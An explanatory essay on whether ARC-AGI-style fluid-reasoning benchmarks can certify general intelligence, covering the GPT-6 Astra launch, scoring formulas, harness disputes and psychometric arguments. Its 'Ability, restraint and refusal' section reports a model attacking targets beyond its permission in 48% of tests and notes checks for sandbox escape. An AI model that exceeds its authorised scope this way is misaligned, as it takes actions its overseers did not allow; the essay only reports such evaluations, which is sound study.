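# Whether a fluid-reasoning benchmark can certify general intelligence, and what one score leaves out

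## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

A fluid-reasoning benchmark is a set of unfamiliar problems that an AI system must solve by working out their rules, relying little on what it already knows. Researchers build such tests because ordinary exams cannot easily distinguish a system that reasons its way to an answer from one that saw the answer in training. A prominent example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation now runs. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means a machine whose intelligence is as broad as a person's. People have long asked whether a high enough score on such a test would prove that a system has general intelligence, and the question became a practical one in September 2026.

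On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the series. The company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the same day, celebrates the result as a major milestone but says of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It also gives two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and can do.

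Brockman's claim was looser than the headlines, since he offered it as a personal belief and left users to decide for themselves. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said "AGI has arrived". A week later, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. OpenAI's launch post does not call Astra AGI, so nobody at the company argued that the 99.9% score made it AGI. Press coverage made that connection. TechRepublic wrote that the benchmark numbers "back some of that confidence" and listed ARC-AGI-3 first among them, giving 48% as the average human tester's score.

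The term AGI has also had legal significance. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that in October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* later believed, but was not certain, that AGI was no longer part of the agreement.

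Claims of this sort have continued, and they need not involve a benchmark. GPT-6 Astra is no longer the newest model in its line, and the blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick calls Anthropic's rival model, Claude Fable 5.2, "almost" AGI based on his own trials, in which it turned a small keyboard into a game console and drew up a business from a one-paragraph request. His standard for AGI is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. Brockman never gave a standard, which makes his claim much harder to check.

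### Three definitions of AGI and the evidence each would need

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A test of this would give people and machines tasks new to both and measure how much experience each needs to succeed. ARC-AGI-3 does this quite directly, using 135 abstract game-like environments. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a controlled study of 458 people who supplied the comparison. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is good evidence about efficiency but much weaker evidence about "any skill", because the environments are all small abstract games, and people also learn skills such as nursing and speaking Portuguese.

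OpenAI's Charter, the company's founding statement of purpose, defines AGI differently. In the wording that Scientific American quotes, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition leaves out speed of learning, so a system that had trained on every office task in existence would qualify even if it picked up new ones slowly. The evidence would have to show a system doing jobs without supervision, across most of the economy, and better than people do them. On launch day OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multistep business workflows across several applications. That result is more relevant to the Charter's definition than the puzzle score is, but without a human score for comparison it can't show whether Astra meets the definition. Brockman's own description in the Stratechery interview,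 however, is closer to ARC Prize's than to the Charter's. He calls AGI "almost this blurry thing" and says the real question is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) divide the range of human cognitive abilities into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would test a system on each faculty separately, compare it with a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report a cognitive profile, meaning a separate score for each faculty instead of one total. A high score in reasoning therefore could not make up for a low one in social cognition. Even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten would need "further scrutiny", they write, because no practical sample of people captures everything that people can do.

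A system could meet either of these definitions without meeting the other. It might learn new games faster than anyone but be unable to run a payroll department for a month, or it might do most paid work well because of long training but do poorly in an unfamiliar game. A claim that a system "is AGI" therefore can't be judged until we know whose definition the speaker is using. A score on ARC-AGI-3 is most directly relevant to ARC Prize's definition.

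### Fluid reasoning and crystallized knowledge

Fluid-reasoning tests are based on a distinction that the psychologist Raymond Cattell drew in the 1940s between fluid reasoning and crystallized knowledge. Fluid reasoning is solving unfamiliar problems by working out their rules, with little help from stored knowledge. Crystallized knowledge is the facts and skills a person has already learned.

A fluid item in the style of the first ARC-AGI test might show three pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, the left-hand grid has a blue shape floating above a red line, and in the right-hand grid the shape has dropped until it touches the line. The solver then gets a fourth left-hand grid, with a new shape and a line down the side, and must draw the matching right-hand grid. Schoolbooks don't contain the answer, so the solver has to guess that the shape moves towards the line wherever the line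 is, and apply that rule. A crystallized item could be "In what year did the Berlin Wall come down?" The solver has to remember the answer, because 1989 cannot be worked out from the wording.

In *ARC-AGI-3*, Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026) place their test firmly on the fluid side because it avoids language and outside knowledge, and the player has to discover even the goal. But an item is fluid only for a solver who has not seen similar ones. Burnell and colleagues ask for private test items for this reason, since a machine that has already met the solutions or strategies is no longer showing general ability. The grid puzzle above becomes a memory test for anyone who practised on a thousand falling shapes last week. What a crystallized item measures can also change. Burnell and colleagues note that if a system can search the internet, a history question measures its searching rather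 than its memory.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise with a general factor, or *g*. A person's score on a fluid-reasoning test is therefore evidence of more than skill at puzzles. Whether machines show the same pattern is a separate question. In both cases, what a score shows is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

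### What a score can be used for

A score can serve as a necessary condition for AGI, as one sign among several, or as a certificate. People switch between these uses without noticing, so it helps to quantify them.

Suppose an observer gives a new system a 10% chance of being generally intelligent. Suppose also that a general system would reach the top score 95% of the time, and that a system with narrower talents would reach it 30% of the time. These are illustrative figures, not estimates. If the system falls short of the top score, the observer's 10% drops below 1%. If it succeeds, the 10% rises only to about 26%:

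0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 0.26

In this example, a general system would almost surely pass, so failure is nearly conclusive evidence of a gap, while success is only encouraging. This makes the score useful as a necessary condition. For it to serve as a certificate, the 30% chance that a narrow system reaches the top score would have to be much lower. If that chance were one in a thousand, success would raise the observer's probability that the system is general from 10% to 99%. Certifying a system as AGI from its score therefore assumes that hardly anything short of AGI could have achieved it. Making the test harder for everyone does not establish this. The evaluator has to rule out other ways of reaching the top score, such as heavy practice on similar puzzles.

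In its firmest statements, ARC Prize treats passing its tests as a necessary condition for AGI. It writes in its human study, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, explained the reasoning in a July 2025 interview, Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*. He said that AGI has not arrived as long as anyone can still find problems that humans can do and AI cannot. Burnell and colleagues similarly write that lagging behind people in any one faculty would show that a system lacks human generality. Even for this modest use, a low score may reveal a gap in the harness and not in the model, since the same Astra model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

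The foundation also uses its scores as one sign among several. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say the series measures generalization from a few examples, which they call "a core aspect of intelligence", though not necessarily the only one.

In the 2025 interview, Kamradt ruled out treating a score as a certificate of general intelligence. He said of ARC-AGI-1, the original grid puzzles, that "it does not measure AGI because it's still in a scoped domain". Each puzzle teaches a small skill and then tests it, so a good score shows that a system can generalize within that narrow domain. The September 2026 disclaimer makes the same point about ARC-AGI-3, whose environments have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world. ARC Prize adds that it warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

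ARC Prize has not always worded its claims so carefully. In late 2025 it told visitors to its website that the benchmark "measures general intelligence through skill acquisition efficiency". On another page it went further, writing that "we can declare the arrival of AGI" once an artificial system matches the learning efficiency of humans. Kamradt commented in OpenAI's launch post that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That would mean parity in learning efficiency only if the benchmark stood in for everything else that people learn, and ARC Prize denies that it does. But a reader who combined his comment with the website's wording could reasonably conclude that Astra had been shown to have general intelligence.

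Kamradt made his "scoped domain" remark more than a year before Astra's result, so the charge of moving the goalposts is weaker here than usual. Scientific American describes that habit as deciding, each time a machine clears a bar, that the bar measured something less than intelligence. The charge has some force against what comes next. Kamradt's working definition of AGI is the point at which nobody can devise a problem that people can solve and AI cannot, so no single test could certify it, only a long failure to write a new one. ARC Prize is now considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and uses the gains to improve itself again. Ordinary volunteers do neither in a test session. If the next test drops the rule that ordinary people can solve it, a machine's failure will no longer show a gap between that machine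 and people.

### Ability, restraint and refusal

ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution, all of which concern getting things done. But much of what people value in a competent colleague is restraint, which takes several different forms.

Inhibitory control is the ability to hold back a strong or habitual response when it is wrong for the goal. A child playing Simon Says uses it to keep both hands down when the leader shouts "Hands up!" without saying "Simon says". Restraint means not taking an available action because it is unwise, harmful or unauthorised, as when a house-sitter with the key to the desk leaves it shut. A person can have one without the other. For example, a burglar who keeps still behind a curtain until the owner has gone back to bed has excellent inhibitory control but little or no restraint.

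Abstention is declining to answer a question because the answer is not known or the question cannot be answered. A visitor who is asked for directions abstains by saying "Sorry, I don't know" instead of guessing a plausible direction. Refusal is declining a request that one could carry out, as when a pharmacist declines to fill a prescription that looks forged. It is over-refusal if the pharmacist turns away a valid prescription because the drug's name sounds alarming.

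Capability is what a system can do when someone directs and equips it to do it, while propensity is what it tends to do by default. A man who can cook a three-course dinner may still eat toast most nights. Burnell and colleagues limit their ten faculties to capabilities and leave propensities, such as willingness to take risks, for separate study.

The Astra launch illustrates nearly all of these terms. With its production safeguards off, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The version OpenAI released to the public has this capability but refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit. OpenAI also tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task would stray beyond the target it had permission to attack. OpenAI reported that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards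 and Astra 0%. ARC Prize noted in a footnote that it saw no evidence of attempts to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment in which the test ran, but neither of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores includes that observation.

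## How ARC-AGI turns behaviour into a score

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet built the first ARC-AGI test around the definition of intelligence in his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objects to tests of skill because a developer can give a program any amount of skill at a known task, such as chess, by writing knowledge into it or training it on unlimited examples. High skill is therefore poor evidence of how the program will do on tasks the developer did not foresee. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start and what it has experienced since.

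Leaving out an average over the different courses that training might take, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

Skill is how well the system performs, and value is how much we care about that level of performance. Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains before it starts, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution still missing when the system's starting knowledge is combined with the simplest program that handles every training example. Chollet measures priors, experience and generalization difficulty by the length of computer programs. If the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 characters long, and the system's starting knowledge leaves only 700 characters to write, its priors are 0.3.

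Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task. The first has priors of 0.1, needs experience of 0.3 and faces a generalization difficulty of 0.6, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second has trained on thousands of similar tasks, so its priors are 0.7, it needs experience of 0.1 and its generalization difficulty is 0.2. It scores 0.2 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.25. With these invented figures, the formula rates the first system six times as intelligent as the second, although they perform equally well.

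Nobody can compute Chollet's formula exactly, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. The ARC-AGI tests measure skill directly and account for the other terms through their design. In the grid puzzles, every solver sees the same few examples, which holds experience constant. ARC-AGI-3 estimates experience by counting moves, which is a loose proxy because the formula counts only relevant new information, while the game score also counts moves down a corridor the player already understands.

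None of the tests measures priors. The designers try to equalise them by relying only on "core knowledge", the basic ideas that some developmental psychologists think people have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and that some things act with a purpose. The games therefore contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers rely mostly on their own judgement for generalization difficulty, although Henry and colleagues applied one check based on program length. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions joined together.

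The lack of a measure of priors is a problem when testing today's models. Chollet writes that "AI systems with more extensive priors should not be benchmarked using such a test", and a model trained on much of the internet has learned from text about many video games. Only relevant priors count in the formula, so irrelevant knowledge does no harm, but the evaluator must still show that nothing in the training data resembles the hidden games.

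Chollet does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. He writes that general intelligence is "not a binary property" but a spectrum, tied to a chosen range of tasks, so on his account no score naturally separates systems that have it from those that don't. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

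### From a grid of digits to a game

In ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, such as the falling-shape one described earlier, the grids have at most 30 by 30 cells, a digit stands for each of ten colours, and there are typically two to six worked examples. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives as one possible rule the removal of everything except the largest structure. A tiny invented puzzle of this kind, with slashes between the rows, could offer two examples:

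- 330 / 300 / 005 becomes 330 / 300 / 000
- 700 / 044 / 044 becomes 000 / 044 / 044

The system then receives 1100 / 0000 / 0222 / 0020 and must return the complete grid 0000 / 0000 / 0222 / 0020. A solver using the rule "delete any single cell" would match both examples but fail here, because the smaller shape now has two cells. This illustrates generalization difficulty, since the simplest rule that fits the examples does not solve the test. A nearly correct grid gets no credit, though scorers commonly allow two attempts. The final score is the percentage of puzzles solved.

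ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but requires more steps of reasoning. The solver must apply rules in sequence and infer what symbols mean. Henry and colleagues report that a typical puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the examples with a game. The model receives the instruction "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and the current screen, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It then chooses its next action from at most seven: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win.

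In a hypothetical game, the model presses a key and a small square moves up one cell, from which the model infers that it controls the square. When it steers the square into a yellow bar, the bar disappears and a shape in the corner rotates. After a few more trials, the model infers that the corner shape probably has to match another shape before an exit will open. Reaching the exit starts the next level, which combines the same mechanics in a harder way. The game changes only when the model acts, so the model can take as long as needed between actions. After a failed attempt, the model has to restart the level, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that the restart counts as an action.

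The designers meant each game to have at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial. In the game ls20, a player pressing keys at random would win the tutorial about once in 355 attempts. For levels in general, the designers aimed for random play to win no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

A person looks at a coloured picture, while a model reads the grid as text. Henry and colleagues say this difference is not what holds models back. On a variant of one game, TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% inside a harness built by researchers at Duke University, with the same text as input. But the harness let the model write Python code to search and transform past screens, so the code may have handled part of the perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) takes the opposite position to Henry and colleagues in its subtitle, "Perception,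 Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3".

### The action-efficiency formula

ARC Prize scores each completed level by comparing the number of actions the AI took with the number a person needed. It names the result Relative Human Action Efficiency:

level score = [ the smaller of 1.15 and (human actions / AI actions) ]²

If the human figure is 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 scores 100%. One that takes 12 scores 69%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Henry and colleagues square the ratio of human to AI actions because otherwise a system that needed twice as many actions as a person would still score 50%. Their 100-action example cannot occur on the official leaderboard because ARC Prize, to save money, stops a run once it reaches five times the human median on a level, which here means 50 actions and a score of 4%.

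The cap of 1.15 allows a little extra credit for beating the human figure. Henry and colleagues describe this as a maximum of 115% per level, but their printed formula squares the 1.15, which allows 132%. No game can score above 100%, so the extra credit can only make up for losses on other levels of the same game. Astra could therefore reach 99.9% without beating the median person on every level.

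Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the last level is worth a third of the total and the first, the tutorial, is worth a fifteenth. If a system matches people on the first three levels but takes twice as many actions as they do on the last two, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 5) / 15, or 55%. If it gets stuck after level three, it scores 6/15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

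The human figure comes from ten members of the public who try each game for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by number of actions and uses the middle person's count, or the higher count if two people are in the middle. People who never finished the level do not affect the baseline, and a game can enter the benchmark even if only two of the ten finish it. The "median human" in these comparisons is therefore the median among people who succeeded. This helps explain the estimate, mentioned earlier, that the average tester scores only 48%. Someone who gets stuck earns nothing for the remaining levels, and squaring lowers slow players' scores more than the cap lets fast players raise theirs.

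The baseline used to be stricter. At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize compared the AI with the second-best of the ten players and capped the score for each level at 1.0, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then led with 0.37%. In April ARC Prize switched to the median and the 1.15 cap. After rescoring, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% and Gemini had 0.40%.

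These changes are small, but the new baseline matters far more at the top of the scale. Suppose the second-best player finished a level in 10 actions and the median finisher in 15. A system that took 15 would have scored 44% under the March rules and now scores 100%. Astra's 99.9% therefore means that it matched or beat the typical successful beginner, an easier standard than the one ARC Prize announced at launch.

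### The scores so far and the harness dispute

Scores on the grid puzzles rose slowly at first. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, the best competition score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. According to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, their system ran without internet access and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

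ARC-AGI-3 moved much faster. These are the official scores on its semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps for testing commercial models:

| Results reported | Model | Official or Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
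| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a Paktechstan news report on results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

The dispute over harnesses began with GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness had lowered the score. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves with brief notes, so the model had to work the game out afresh each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could look back over at most about 42 screens.

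OpenAI then switched on two settings from its own products. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, summarised a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth as much output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two figures come from different games. Henry and colleagues call the public set "materially easier", so they refuse to report scores on it.

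In a conciliatory reply, which The Decoder added to its article, Chollet accepted general settings open to every customer but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it tolerable if they reported the settings and the cost.

By September ARC Prize was running Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, in a form outsiders cannot read, and compacts long conversations.

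TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues for 62.7%, Astra's score in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. That harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so a difference in scores is more likely to reflect the models. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points higher, even with its reasoning effort set to none. TNW concludes that the 99.9% score belongs to "an assembled system". ARC Prize also had reason to distrust elaborate harnesses in general. The Duke harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on TR87 but left it at 0.0% on another game, BP35, which suggests that the harness's builders had supplied a strategy for one kind of game.

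This last objection does not apply to the Provider Adapter, which contains no advice about games. OpenAI can also point out that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way, so the Standard harness tests the model in a condition its customers need never encounter. The results by effort level fit OpenAI's diagnosis. In the Standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifts its score from 38.6% to 62.7%, as expected if the model has to reconstruct its understanding at every turn. In the adapter, the score stays between 98.4% and 99.9% over the same range, which suggests that a model that keeps its reasoning no longer needs most of the extra thinking.

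ARC Prize designed the score to compare machines with people, and the adapter figure suits that purpose better because the human testers did not lose their train of thought after each key press. The Standard figure is better for comparing different companies' models. It also reflects a real ability, judging what to write down, since a system that did this perfectly would lose little by relying on notes. TNW admits to having printed a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol, which serves neither purpose because the two figures differ in both model and harness. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Since December, adapter scores have been so close to 100% that only the Standard harness still separates the leading models.

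### What the formula leaves out

The score's largest omission is everything a model does between actions. Reasoning, calls to other software and abandoned plans do not lower the score, however long they take. A model can therefore write a small program that imitates the game, try thousands of moves in it, and submit only the best sequence. ARC Prize observed something close to this in Astra, which turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them.

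Because the score does not count computation, a low action count is weaker evidence of fast learning. The count combines the moves a player uses to discover the rules with those it uses to carry out a plan. Suppose a person takes 30 actions to understand a level and 20 to finish it, while a machine takes 38 to understand it but then finds the shortest possible route, which takes 12. Both take 50 actions, so the machine scores 100% even though it needed more exploration. Henry and colleagues estimate the shortest possible route through each game, which would help to separate the two parts, but the score does not use this estimate.

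ARC Prize reports cost separately from the score. Its *Leaderboard* plots performance against cost and says that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". Astra's Standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, and the adapter run cost about $342 a game. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of roughly nine games, plus $5 for each game solved, which comes to about $20 per solved game. People were therefore still much cheaper in the same month that the action score showed parity. In 2019, Chollet left computation, time and energy out of his definition of intelligence, but said they could be added as other kinds of efficiency.

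Slow but correct solutions also score poorly. A system that finishes all five levels of a game with 1.6 times the human number of actions scores 39%, slightly less than one that matches people on three levels and never solves the other two. Many employers would prefer the slower system. The cut-off at five times the human median may lower such scores further. Henry and colleagues call its effect negligible because the level where the agent is stopped would have earned little anyway, but their wording suggests that stopping the agent ends the whole game. If so, the agent also loses the later, more valuable levels, where it might have been quick.

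Risk is another of the efficiencies that Chollet set aside, and the benchmark's designers overstate how well their formula captures it. They say that an action count accounts for risk, since fewer actions mean less exposure to hazards. That is true of a player who blunders about, but not of one who rushes past a hazard without checking it, because checking adds actions and getting through by luck carries no penalty. Losing a life lowers the score only through the actions needed to recover, and a restart undoes all the damage. The cap has a similar weakness. Henry and colleagues introduced it in case an AI found an exploit that finished a 20-action level in two, but such an exploit still earns more than a full human score for the level.

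Before the launch, Chollet and colleagues listed "alignment" among the new capabilities that ARC-AGI-3 would require, along with exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition. Alignment is not one of the finished test's four components, and the scoring formula has no term for it.

### The residual gap and the next test

ARC Prize says the whole series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. Henry and colleagues call this gap "definitionally a moving target". The method, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* sums up as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", is to find things that people do easily and AI does badly, build a test of them, and replace the test when AI catches up.

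A test built this way is useful for directing research, but its designers choose the tasks partly because current models fail them. A very low score at launch therefore reflects that choice more than the general distance between machines and people, and a perfect score later shows only that this particular gap has closed. That fits poorly with the foundation's claim in March, reported in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, that ARC-AGI-3 would signal the arrival of AGI.

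Purpose-built systems have also been closing the gap. The AI lab Tufa Labs won the August 2025 preview competition with 12.58% on three hidden games. In December 2026 it won the full ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, though Faisal reports that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Entrants can design their systems for this one benchmark, so competition scores are weak evidence of generality.

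ARC Prize now plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just the application of known ones. The present formula will be hard to carry over because it depends on a definite end to each level and a count of the actions a person took to reach it, and an invention has neither.

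## Why one reasoning test can stand for general intelligence in people

### The coverage objection

ARC Prize keeps replacing its tests because each one leaves something out. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no test could avoid this. Their title comes from a Sesame Street storybook in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. He walks through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, opens a door marked "Everything Else", and ends up outdoors. Raji and colleagues think that treating a benchmark as a measure of "general" ability repeats the museum's mistake, because a benchmark is a finite set of data with a scoring rule, and particular people chose both for particular reasons.

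One case Raji and colleagues discuss is GLUE, a set of English tasks meant to test general language understanding. Its creators gathered about 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped some because of licensing problems or awkward formats. The eight or nine remaining tasks all involved single sentences or pairs of sentences. GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, was only a little broader, yet when a Microsoft model passed the human score on it in January 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues don't think a bigger benchmark would help. They would use benchmarks only for narrow, well-described tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a system's errors.

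Some of this criticism doesn't apply to ARC-AGI. Raji and colleagues complain that benchmark builders collect whatever tasks are convenient instead of starting from a theory of the ability. Chollet did start from a theory, but ARC-AGI is still a finite collection of games.

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two faults that a test can have. Construct underrepresentation means the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the ability. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the ability affects the scores. It can make a test too hard, as when a history exam penalises pupils who know the history but read slowly. It can also make a test too easy, as when a musician takes a sight-reading test and finds a piece she has practised for years. Messick thinks every assessment has both faults to some degree.

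He also insists that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test, so a score such as Astra's can support one claim and not another even if the test has no flaws.

### A measure that leaves nothing out

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without leaving anything out. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they describe it informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then take "wide" as literally as mathematics allows:

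Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of [ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) ]

Here π is the agent, which may be a program, an animal or a person. An environment μ is anything that sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. In one of their examples, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, which is at most 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could describe, including chess, the coin game and infinitely many others.

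K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because they think intelligence involves Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. The usual answer to "2, 4, 6, 8, what comes next?" is 10, and 58 would be marked wrong, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the fifth.

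The weights are the most disputable part of the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls Legg and Hutter's work a conscientious effort but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for it. Oddly, nursing by itself would get almost no weight compared with guessing coin flips, because a program that described a hospital ward would be enormously long. Legg and Hutter accept that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, similarly gets a very low score, because chess has little weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. They even wonder whether people would do much better than some learning algorithms, since so much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

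Nobody can calculate this measure exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate Chollet's. Legg and Hutter say that a practical test could only estimate it from a finite sample of environments. They compare this with testing whether a sequence of digits is random. A sequence that passes every statistical check may still have a pattern nobody looked for, and someone who knew the checks in advance could build a regular sequence that passed them all. So even if the definition covers every environment, a test covers only some of them, and a system that scores well on those may still fail in others.

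### The reply from psychometrics

Tests for people are small samples too, yet a psychologist can learn a fair amount from an hour of puzzles about how someone will do at tasks unlike the puzzles. Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, can fully accept the coverage objection and reply that a test can predict an ability without covering it. A few millilitres of blood can represent all five litres because blood is well mixed. Whether a small sample of mental abilities is similarly informative depends on how strongly those abilities are correlated.

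In people they are, to a useful extent. Charles Spearman reported the positive correlations between tests in 1904 and proposed g to explain them in 1927, as Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022) recount in *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*. The correlations were often weak, however. According to *The Raven’s Coloured Progressive Matrices in Healthy Children*, this led Spearman to divide what each test measures into a part that it shares with all the others and a part unique to it. Adding a term for luck and lapses of attention gives the usual model:

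score = loading × g + specific ability + error

The score and g are both measured in standard deviations above or below the average. One standard deviation is 15 points on the IQ scale. The loading is the correlation between the test and g, and squaring it gives the share of the variance in scores that g accounts for. A test with a loading of 0.7 shares 0.7², or 49%, of its variance with g. The other 51% comes from specific ability and error.

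About one person in 740 scores 3 standard deviations above average on this test. The best estimate of such a person's g is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 standard deviations above average, with an uncertainty of √(1 − 0.49), or about 0.7 standard deviations. In IQ terms, a person who scores 145 has an expected g of about 131, give or take 11 points. The estimate is lower than the score because people with extreme scores usually also have some specific talent or good luck. If the scores follow the normal bell curve, only about one in ten of these people is as exceptional in g as on the test, but fewer than one in 500 has a below-average g.

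A test score predicts performance on another test less well than it predicts g. If a second test also has a loading of 0.7, and the two share nothing but g, they correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Our high scorer can then expect to score about 1.5 standard deviations above average on the second test, with a spread of nearly 0.9. About one in 20 such people would score below average on it. A prediction this good would help an employer choose among strangers, but it would be a poor basis for promising that any particular high scorer could do well on the second test.

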